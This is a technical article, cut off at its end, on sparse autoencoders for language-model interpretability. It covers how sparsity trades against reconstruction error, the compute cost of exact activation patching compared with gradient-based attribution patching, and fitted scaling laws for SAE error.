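# Sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders for frontier-scale language models

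## Sparse autoencoders, patching and the question asked in 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few components from a long learned list. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. They are appealing because the components often match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, while the model's own units mostly do not. The approximation loses information, and it loses more when the sum may contain fewer components. The severity of this tradeoff in the largest models affects which methods researchers need to find the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues made this connection in *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2024.

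### Activations, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is any intermediate result of this computation. The residual stream is the vector that runs through the whole stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

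Attention layers, which move information between token positions, alternate along the stream with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions.

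Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to analyze a model neuron by neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an investigator learns very little from knowing that it is active.

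The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

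Superposition causes interference because feature directions that are not quite at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Rare features are seldom active together, which keeps this interference tolerable, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. The question asked in 2024 concerns the gap between active features and neurons.

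### The SAE and its loss

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list. An SAE does this with two matrices. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers into a vector $f$ with $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

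$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is that feature's coefficient, so the reconstruction is the bias plus $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero. The number $M$ is the dictionary size, or width. Some papers call the learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts the model represents, since the two may not match.

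Training minimises a loss with two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the coefficients, and so did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. An L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it penalizes the size of a coefficient as well as its presence, and so pushes every active coefficient below its best value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead made $S$ the count of non-zero coefficients, and gave each feature a learned threshold below which its coefficient is zero (the JumpReLU). TopK keeps the $K$ largest coefficients and needs no penalty. In all three designs, more sparsity usually means a worse reconstruction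 for a fixed dictionary size and training method, so the two aims are "naturally in tension", as Rajamanoharan and colleagues put it.

A case small enough to do by hand shows the tension. Take the activation $x = (6, 3, 2, 1)$, set the biases to zero, and let four features $d_1$ to $d_4$ point along the four axes. An encoder that uses the same directions gives 6, 3, 2 and 1 before any thresholding. A threshold of 2.5 lets two features through:

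$$\hat{x} = 6d_1 + 3d_2 = (6, 3, 0, 0), \qquad \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = 2^2 + 1^2 = 5$$

Lowering the threshold to 1.5 admits a third:

$$\hat{x} = 6d_1 + 3d_2 + 2d_3 = (6, 3, 2, 0), \qquad \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = 1^2 = 1$$

The squared length of $x$ is 50, so two features leave 10% of it unexplained and three leave 2%. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, the two losses are $5 + 2\lambda$ and $1 + 3\lambda$, so adding the third feature lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is below 4. An L1 penalty would also shrink the coefficients. The first coefficient would minimise $(6-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which gives $c = 6 - \lambda/2$, or 5.5 instead of 6 when $\lambda = 1$.

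A wider dictionary can give a better reconstruction at the same sparsity, because some of its features match common combinations of others. If we add a fifth feature, $d_5$, pointing along $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, it can produce $(6, 3, 0, 0)$ alone with a suitable coefficient. Then $d_5$ and $d_3$ together reach the error that previously took three features, provided the encoder learns to leave $d_1$ and $d_2$ off.

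### How researchers measure sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of features per token with a non-zero coefficient, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Reconstruction error has two standard measures. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large open release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used both.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), or normalised error, compares the SAE with the laziest possible reconstruction, which is to predict the mean activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

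$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than using the mean. If the toy activation were typical of its model and the mean were zero, the FVU would be 0.10 with two features and 0.02 with three. Some papers, including *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), write the numerator as the variance of the error, which is equivalent when the errors average to zero.

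Delta loss measures how much the reconstruction error worsens the model's predictions. Researchers replace the true activation with $\hat{x}$, run the rest of the model, and record how much the prediction loss rises. That loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token. FVU and delta loss don't always rise together, because FVU counts every part of the error equally, whether or not later layers depend on it. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly comparable for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

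### The SAEs of 2023

The example behind the 2024 question comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained about the simplest language model that has an MLP, with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, on 100 billion tokens of text. They then trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

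Many of those features were far more specific than any neuron. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. An annotator scored neurons and features for interpretability, without knowing which were which, on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features, which the annotator rated separately at different levels of activity.

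Bricken and colleagues measured error with a metric related to delta loss. They compared the increase in loss from replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's output to the increase from deleting those activations altogether. By this measure, the 4,096-feature SAE recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the largest SAE, which they also trained with a low sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. They considered these percentages overestimates because a model with its only MLP removed is an especially poor baseline. They also expected each further portion of the loss to take more features to explain than the one before.

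### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

A list of features does not show which of them produce a particular behaviour. The standard causal test is activation patching, whose other names include interchange intervention and causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It needs two prompts that differ in one detail, and a metric for the behaviour. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The metric is the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

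A node is any unit whose effect one wants to measure, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, at one token position. In the version of Kramár and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on the first ("clean") prompt, overwrites one node with the value it takes on the second ("noise") prompt, lets everything downstream recompute, and reads off the metric. Write $g(a)$ for the metric on the clean prompt when the node has the value $a$. The node's effect is then

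$$I = g(a_{noise}) - g(a_{clean})$$

Nanda patches in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether a node is sufficient to restore the behaviour rather than whether the behaviour depends on it. In either direction, the result is exact for that intervention, and each node requires its own forward pass (one run of the model).

Attribution patching (AtP) replaces the rerun with calculus. The first-order Taylor expansion of $g$ around the clean value is

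$$g(a_{noise}) \approx g(a_{clean}) + (a_{noise} - a_{clean})^{\top}\, \nabla g(a_{clean})$$

Subtracting $g(a_{clean})$ from both sides leaves an estimate of the effect:

$$\hat{I}_{AtP} = (a_{noise} - a_{clean})^{\top}\, \nabla g(a_{clean})$$

The estimate is the change in the node's value times the gradient of the metric with respect to that node. Computing it for every node takes three passes in total: one forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the nodes' values, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, to get the gradients.

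The estimate is accurate only when $g$ is close to a straight line between the node's two values. If $g(a) = a^2$ and the node moves from 2 to 2.1, the true effect is 0.41 and the estimate is 0.40. If it moves from 2 to 5, the true effect is 21 and the estimate is 12. Nanda found that the approximation worked decently for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream at a position. He recommended using it for exploration and checking the top candidates with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues use it in the same way, and their paper is largely about reducing the number of important nodes it misses.

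SAE features fit into this scheme without much change. Cunningham and colleagues patched them by computing each feature's coefficient on both prompts and moving the activation along the feature's direction by the difference. For a single feature $j$,

$$x' = x + (f_j^{noise} - f_j^{clean})\, d_j$$

The part of $x$ that the SAE failed to rebuild does not change. By the chain rule, the AtP estimate for the same feature is the change in its coefficient times the dot product of $d_j$ with the gradient at $x$. If the coefficient is zero on both prompts, then $x' = x$, so the effect is exactly zero and there is no need to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested patching on a task much like the John and Mary one, in a model with 410 million parameters. They needed fewer patches with SAE features than with principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to bring the model's output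 equally close to its target.

### The question

Near the end of their paper, in a paragraph on possible applications, Kramár and colleagues observed that an SAE usually has many more nodes than the part of the transformer it describes. With more nodes to test, exact patching takes more compute and a fast gradient estimate becomes more useful. But most features have no effect on a given forward pass, because they are not active. For example, they noted that some successful SAEs by Bricken and colleagues had 10 to 20 active features at a token position, for an MLP of about 500 neurons. They estimated that this leaves 20 to 50 times fewer nodes to test than there would be with neurons, so methods that test nodes one after another stay practical in larger models than they otherwise would.

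They wrote that it was still open "what degree of sparsity is feasible with tolerable reconstruction error" in models of practical relevance or at the state of the art, so the example might not carry over. They added that the gradient methods of their paper "may become more important again" in such models. They put no number on "tolerable" and gave no reconstruction error alongside the 10 to 20 active features.

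## The cost argument: counting the runs that exact testing needs

Exact patching takes one run of the model per node, so the cost argument of Kramár and colleagues is at bottom a count of nodes. Suppose that a prompt has $T$ tokens, that the model has $L$ layers with one SAE each, and that $k$ features (the L0) are active per token in each layer. Only active features need a run, so one pair of prompts takes about

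$$N_{exact} \approx T \times L \times k$$

runs. The formula also works for neurons if $k$ is the number of neurons in a layer, since a neuron rarely has exactly the same value on two different prompts. AtP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for any $k$. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass, which makes AtP about as expensive as four exact tests.

Each exact test is itself a run over all $T$ tokens, so the total compute grows with the square of the prompt's length. It grows linearly with L0.

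### The count for a 70-billion-parameter model

Kramár and colleagues take Chinchilla 70B as their example of a large model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe it as having 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, with four times as many neurons per MLP layer, or 32,768. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, this gives

$$1{,}024 \times 80 \times 32{,}768 \approx 2.7 \text{ billion}$$

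neuron nodes. The training run is a useful yardstick for what it would cost to test them all. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens and estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token, of which the forward pass accounts for about two. By this estimate, testing every neuron exactly on a single pair of prompts would take about 65% as much compute as training the model did.

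The table repeats the calculation for fewer nodes per layer, and for a 100,000-token transcript in a model of the same shape. The figures assume that every test repeats the whole run, and they exclude the part of attention's compute that grows with the square of the text's length.

| Nodes per token in each layer | Runs, 1,024 tokens | Compute as a share of training | Runs, 100,000 tokens | Compute as a multiple of training |
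|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 (all neurons) | 2.7 billion | 65% | 262 billion | 6,200 |
| 1,638 (20 times fewer) | 134 million | 3.3% | 13 billion | 310 |
| 655 (50 times fewer) | 54 million | 1.3% | 5.2 billion | 125 |
| L0 of 1,000 | 82 million | 2.0% | 8 billion | 190 |
| L0 of 100 | 8.2 million | 0.2% | 800 million | 19 |
| L0 of 20 | 1.6 million | 0.04% | 160 million | 3.8 |

The 20-fold and 50-fold rows apply the reduction that Kramár and colleagues estimated from the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. The last row applies the L0 from the same example. The results for Chinchilla differ greatly because its layers are 64 times as wide as the 512-neuron layer in the example. If L0 grows in proportion to width, 10 to 20 active features become 640 to 1,280 in Chinchilla, and the reduction is the same in every model. If L0 stays at 10 to 20, the reduction grows with width and reaches a factor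 of 1,600 to 3,300 in Chinchilla. If L0 grew with the square root of width, it would rise eightfold, to between 80 and 160, and Chinchilla would need 7 to 13 million runs. So we can't infer much about a large model from a ratio measured in a small one unless we also know how L0 scales.

### Prompt length matters as much as sparsity

Most patching experiments use very short prompts. The three single prompt pairs that Kramár and colleagues tested have between 7 and 15 tokens. With 20 tokens and an L0 of 100, exact testing of every active feature in a model of Chinchilla's shape takes 160,000 short runs. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish them in about 19 minutes. The same chip would need 34 days at 1,024 tokens and almost 900 years at 100,000 tokens. AtP on the 100,000-token transcript would take a little over two minutes, if the memory were available.

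For short prompts, exhaustive testing is feasible whether L0 is 100 or 1,000. For transcripts as long as those AI agents now produce, it takes more compute than the training run even at an L0 of 20. Sparsity determines whether the test is practical only at intermediate lengths of roughly a thousand tokens, where the test takes about a week on that chip at an L0 of 20 and most of a year at an L0 of 1,000.

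### How well the gradient estimate finds the important nodes

An estimate that takes little compute is useful only if it identifies the right nodes. Kramár and colleagues tested this in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The nodes were MLP neurons in one set of experiments and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in the other, with each of these four counted as a separate node at each token position. An attention head forms a query vector at each position, compares it with the key vectors of that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

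They compared methods by what they call the cost of verified recall. A method first ranks all nodes by estimated effect, and the experimenter then runs exact patching on them in that order until the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects have all been patched. The cost is the total number of forward passes in both steps. A perfect ranking would need exactly $K$ runs. A false positive adds only one run, but a false negative can add many, because the experimenter has to go a long way down the list to reach it.

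AtP had four competitors, all based on real interventions:

- *Iterative* patches the nodes one by one in random order.
- *Subsampling* patches many random sets of nodes at once, and compares the average effect of the sets that contain a given node with the average of those that don't.
- *Blocks* divides the nodes into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole, and then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
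- *Hierarchical* does the same with groups inside groups.

The last three methods can need far fewer runs than there are nodes. If a single node carried the whole effect, repeatedly splitting groups in three would find it among 2.7 billion nodes in about 60 runs. But these methods assume that the effect of patching a set is close to the sum of its members' effects, and they can miss important nodes in large groups when effects of opposite sign cancel.

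AtP beat all four alternatives. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated sentences, where the intervention changes much more than one name. When Kramár and colleagues looked for only 90% of the top nodes, the remaining misses were a small minority. This is good evidence that AtP works well for neurons and attention heads in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They did not test SAE features, whose gradients need their own experiments.

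### Two ways to miss an important node

The most common false negatives were attention queries and keys, because of saturation. When one position already receives nearly all of a head's attention, a small change in its score has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still move the attention elsewhere. If only one key varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of its score relative to the competing positions. If that score falls from 6 to −2, the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The gradient at 6 is about 0.0025, so AtP predicts a drop of 0.02, which is 45 times too small.

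Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy called the QK fix, which recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after. A naive implementation for keys takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. They reduce this growth to the square, so the fix takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

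Cancellation is the other cause. A node can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and an important node drops far down the ranking.

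To catch these cases, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. This takes $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if intermediate results are reused. For Chinchilla, that is 40 to 80 passes. The evidence that cancellation causes the misses is fairly weak. Of the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect at all.

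AtP with both fixes is called AtP\*, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single prompt pairs. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt and so matters less in an average. Even with all 80 extra backward passes, AtP\* needs only a tiny fraction of the computation of the 8.2 million runs that an L0 of 100 would require.

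Other refinements need more computation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, averaged the gradient over ten points between a node's two values, a technique called integrated gradients. Only nodes in the same layer can share this computation, so a model with 80 layers would need at least 800 gradient computations. For models of 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task. A variant that needs less computation moves the input embeddings, rather than each node, along the path between the two prompts. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), it takes one forward and backward pass per step, however many connections the experimenter scores.

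### Gradient first, exact checks afterwards

Kramár and colleagues mainly use AtP as a prefilter before exact patching of the top candidates, though they allow skipping the exact step in some cases where neither false negatives nor false positives matter much. If someone wants the thousand most important nodes and the ranking is good, they need a little over a thousand runs, whether the model has 8 million active nodes or 2.7 billion. L0 barely affects this number, but it matters a great deal for someone who wants exact values for every node or doesn't trust the ranking.

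Kramár and colleagues also checked the ranking without testing every node. After setting aside the top 1,024 nodes, they patched random subsets of the rest and used a statistical test to bound the largest effect that a missed node could have. Each run gives some information about every node, so the bound tightens with far fewer runs than there are nodes. The check takes even less compute for a set of many prompts, because every run can use a different prompt pair.

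The number of exact checks the prefilter needs depends heavily on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed exact patching and AtP on Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Patching all 14,336 neurons of one MLP layer took between 53 and 125 seconds, and AtP took about 0.3 seconds. They treated each neuron as one component, so testing every token position separately would multiply the patching times by the length of the prompt. At the speeds they measured, patching 100 active features at one position would take between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds, not much longer than AtP.

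They also measured how many exact checks were needed to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, starting with the largest AtP estimates. Subject-verb agreement needed 32, a task like the John and Mary one needed 2,416, and factual recall needed 5,664, or 40% of the layer. The number can be high because a large estimate does not imply a large error, so checking the largest estimates first can leave most of the error in place.

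With a budget of 256 checks, the paper's own method uses 64 on a representative sample of neurons and 192 on the largest estimates. It then shifts all unchecked estimates by the median error in the sample. With the same running time, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with checking only the largest estimates. It did not noticeably change which neurons ranked in the top ten, since both methods already found nearly all of them. The extra accuracy therefore matters mainly to people who want the sizes of the effects rather than a short list of neurons.

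Zhang and Wang screen all components with AtP, flag the unreliable estimates, and correct those with a second-order term that accounts for the curvature of the metric. Computing this term for one component takes one forward and two backward passes, which is more than an exact patch takes. In the Gemma-2-9B comparison of Zhang and colleagues, correcting 256 neurons this way took nearly 19 seconds per layer. Exact checks gave a lower error on all three tasks in less than 3 seconds. For single neurons, at least, it seems better to use the compute for exact interventions once the gradient has produced a list.

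Researchers can also avoid an exhaustive sweep by patching coarse components first, such as whole layers, and patching finer ones only where the coarse patch has an effect, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise. This method needs no gradients, but it can miss small components whose effects cancel within a larger one.

### What the simple count leaves out

The formula $T \times L \times k$ is a first approximation of the number of runs. Several of its assumptions can change the result by more than raising L0 from 100 to 1,000 would.

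Exact testing has to cover every feature that is active on either prompt, since any of them can have an effect. If each prompt activates 100 features at a position and they share 60, there are 140 to test, and the most there could be is 200. Experiments that set a feature to zero, instead of to its value on a second prompt, need only the features active on one prompt. The number of tests also grows with the number of SAEs. Marks and colleagues trained three per layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. With an L0 of 100 for each SAE, three per layer would bring Chinchilla to 25 million nodes on 1,024 tokens. Marks and colleagues also include an error node for each SAE at each position, which would only raise each 100 to 101.

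Nearly all current language models are causal, so the activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones. If two prompts are identical up to token 900 of 1,024, their activations up to that point are also identical. Patching them has no effect, so almost 90% of the tests can be skipped. The remaining runs can reuse cached results. A patch at one position and layer changes only later layers, at that position and after it, so a typical run recomputes about a quarter of the work.

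This reuse is exact in principle, which is also why storing attention keys and values does not affect a model's accuracy, as *Prompt Cache* (2023) explains. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), six models generated the same 30 tokens with and without stored results, and took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without them. Those timings are for ordinary text generation, so they don't apply directly to patching. Caching can change the conclusion for long transcripts. If the two versions of a 100,000-token transcript differ only in the last 1,000 tokens, an L0 of 100 leaves 8 million tests, each over at most 1,000 tokens, plus the compute needed to attend to the stored text. If the difference is near the start, there is almost no saving beyond the factor of four.

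Researchers usually average over many pairs of prompts because a single pair can be unrepresentative. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), with $n$ prompts and $k$ components in total, exact patching takes on the order of $nk$ runs and AtP on the order of $n$. One of Kramár and colleagues' test sets has 120 pairs. At 1,024 tokens each and an L0 of 100, exact patching would take nearly a billion runs, or about a quarter of Chinchilla's training compute. AtP would need 360 passes, and checking a thousand candidates on every pair would add 120,000.

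Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this last set of runs by learning each component's typical error from 50 prompts and applying the correction to other prompts. For attention heads in two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall. But on the name task it raised the error for one model by 52%, so it is not yet a safe substitute for checking.

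**Edges.** A list of important nodes doesn't show how they work together. For that, researchers test edges, meaning the direct influence of one node on a later one. Nodes add up across layers, but edges multiply. If every active feature can influence every active feature in later layers at the same position, the number of edges is

$$N_{edges} \approx T \times k^2 \times \frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

For Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens, an L0 of 100 gives 32 billion edges and an L0 of 1,000 gives 3.2 trillion, not counting edges that attention creates between positions. Raising L0 tenfold gives ten times as many nodes and a hundred times as many edges. Even at an L0 of 100, there are more edges than the model has neuron nodes, so testing every edge exactly is infeasible with or without SAEs.

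Gradients can also estimate the effects of edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used two forward passes and one backward pass to score all edges between attention heads and MLP layers. Testing every edge exactly took too much compute even in GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. In a smaller model where they could run the exact tests, the estimates matched the exact effects poorly ($R^2$ = 0.27) and were often about twice as large. Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered hand-found circuits better overall than an existing method that prunes edges by exact patching. Screening edges with the gradient estimates and then running the exact method on those that remained worked better than screening alone.

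Sparsity also reduces the computation that gradient methods need for edges. The number of passes stays constant, but each edge needs its own dot product, so the arithmetic between passes grows with the number of edges. By a formula from Kramár and colleagues, Chinchilla would need about as many multiplications as four forward passes at an L0 of 100, and about as many as 370 forward passes at an L0 of 1,000.

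In practice, researchers filter the nodes first. Marks and colleagues discard every node with an estimated effect below a threshold, then apply a second threshold to the edges. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) computes edges only into the features with the largest effects at each layer and group of positions. If 100 nodes remain, there are at most 4,950 edges between them, which is few enough to test exactly.

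Some papers count every feature in the dictionary when they explain why exact testing is impractical. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls a search over nearly 600,000 features intractable, and *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) says the compute needed is proportional to the number of features in the model. Both papers measure the effect of removing a feature. Removing a feature that is already off changes nothing, so the exact test would need runs only for the active features.

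The full dictionary does matter for predicting what would happen if an inactive feature were switched on. Kramár and colleagues raise this as a possible use of AtP\* for steering, where an experimenter changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature to its activations. With a million features per layer, testing Chinchilla on 1,024 tokens would involve 82 trillion cases, and a low L0 would not reduce that number. The gradient covers all of them with little extra computation, since the AtP estimate works for inactive features as well as active ones. But the estimate is only first-order, and it may be inaccurate when a feature is switched on strongly enough to change behaviour.

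## Training sweeps: how error falls as more features are allowed

The node counts in the cost argument are for a fixed L0, but whoever trains the SAE chooses that value, and a lower L0 comes with higher reconstruction error. Researchers measure this tradeoff with training sweeps, in which they train many SAEs on the same activations, vary the dictionary size or the number of active features, and record the error of each SAE.

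### The scaling law for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran such a sweep at OpenAI on GPT-4, which was then a frontier model. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, until the error stopped falling. Before training, they centred each activation and scaled it to length one, so that tokens with unusually large activations would not dominate the result. Their error is the FVU of these rescaled activations. For a dictionary of $n$ features, of which $k$ are active on each token, they fitted

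$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

The formula is easier to read as a sum of two power laws:

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary size $n$ grows. Its exponent gets larger with $k$, so a bigger dictionary helps more when more features may be active. The second term does not depend on $n$, so a bigger dictionary does not reduce it.

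For a dictionary of 131,072 features with 128 active, $\ln n = 11.78$ and $\ln k = 4.85$. The first exponent is $-0.50 + 1.26 - 0.20 - 2.40 = -1.84$, which gives an error of 0.159. The second is $-1.32 - 0.41 = -1.73$, which gives 0.177. The total is 0.336, so the SAE leaves about a third of the variance unexplained, and more than half of that would remain even with a larger dictionary.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of $k$. The column for 16.8 million features extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries in the joint fit, which had on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 features.

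| Active features per token ($k$) | Exponent of $n$ | Error, 131,072 features | Error, 16.8 million features | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

With 20 active features, as in the 2024 example, the formula gives an error of about 0.45 at 131,072 features in total. Going from 32 to 512 active features multiplies the number of exact node tests by 16 and the number of edges by 256, but reduces the error only from 0.42 to 0.27.

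With a larger dictionary, an SAE can reach the same error with fewer active features, but it takes much more compute to train. By the formula, an SAE with 128 active features out of 131,072 has the same error as one with 64 out of about 440,000, or one with 32 out of about 2.4 million. The SAE with 32 active features would need a quarter as many exact tests as the one with 128. But Gao and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed to train a GPT-4 SAE to convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$. If the compute per token is proportional to $n$, the 2.4-million-feature SAE takes more than 100 times as much compute to train as the 131,072-feature one. The extra compute may still be worthwhile, since developers train an SAE once and can then use it for any number of experiments.

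When Gao and colleagues held $k$ fixed and varied only the dictionary size, delta loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. So among SAEs that differ only in dictionary size, a lower FVU means less damage to the model's predictions.

### The constant term is an extrapolation

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect an irreducible error term, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies whether the curve is also affected by multidimensional features, each of which can take up many dictionary entries.

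Adding active features barely reduces the constant term. Its exponent is only 0.085, so halving it would take about 3,500 times as many active features ($k$). The formula would stop applying long before that, because it holds only when $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activation, and reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension.

The constant isn't necessarily a hard limit. In Gao and colleagues' fit of error against training compute, it is 0.09, about half its value in the joint formula, although the two fits may not describe the same $k$. The formula also can't hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single feature. Such a dictionary would be useless for interpretation, so a lower error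 at a given L0 is not always an improvement.

The estimated constant also depends on the other terms in the fit. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) refitted the law layer by layer on 844 SAEs from the Gemma Scope release, covering all 68 layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a constant term. At three of these, all in the smaller model, the exponent at $k = 50$ was between 0.12 and 0.23 without a constant term and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. The same slow decline in error can therefore be fitted with a small exponent and no floor, or with a larger exponent and a large floor, and the two fits predict very different errors for a dictionary a hundred times larger.

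Zaher and colleagues also found that error varied a lot by layer and was highest in the middle of the network. Allowing more active features lowered error at every layer without changing the shape of the curve. The exponent for dictionary size was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the network, where Gao and colleagues took their activations. Its peak was close to the 0.181 that the GPT-4 formula gives for $k = 50$. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma 2, its middle layers would be harder to reconstruct than the formula suggests, and a larger dictionary would help them less.

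### How the activation rule changes the curve

The curve also depends on the rule that decides which features are active. The SAEs of 2023 used an L1 penalty and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The penalty makes the coefficients smaller, as in the earlier example where 6 became 5.5, and this effect is called shrinkage.

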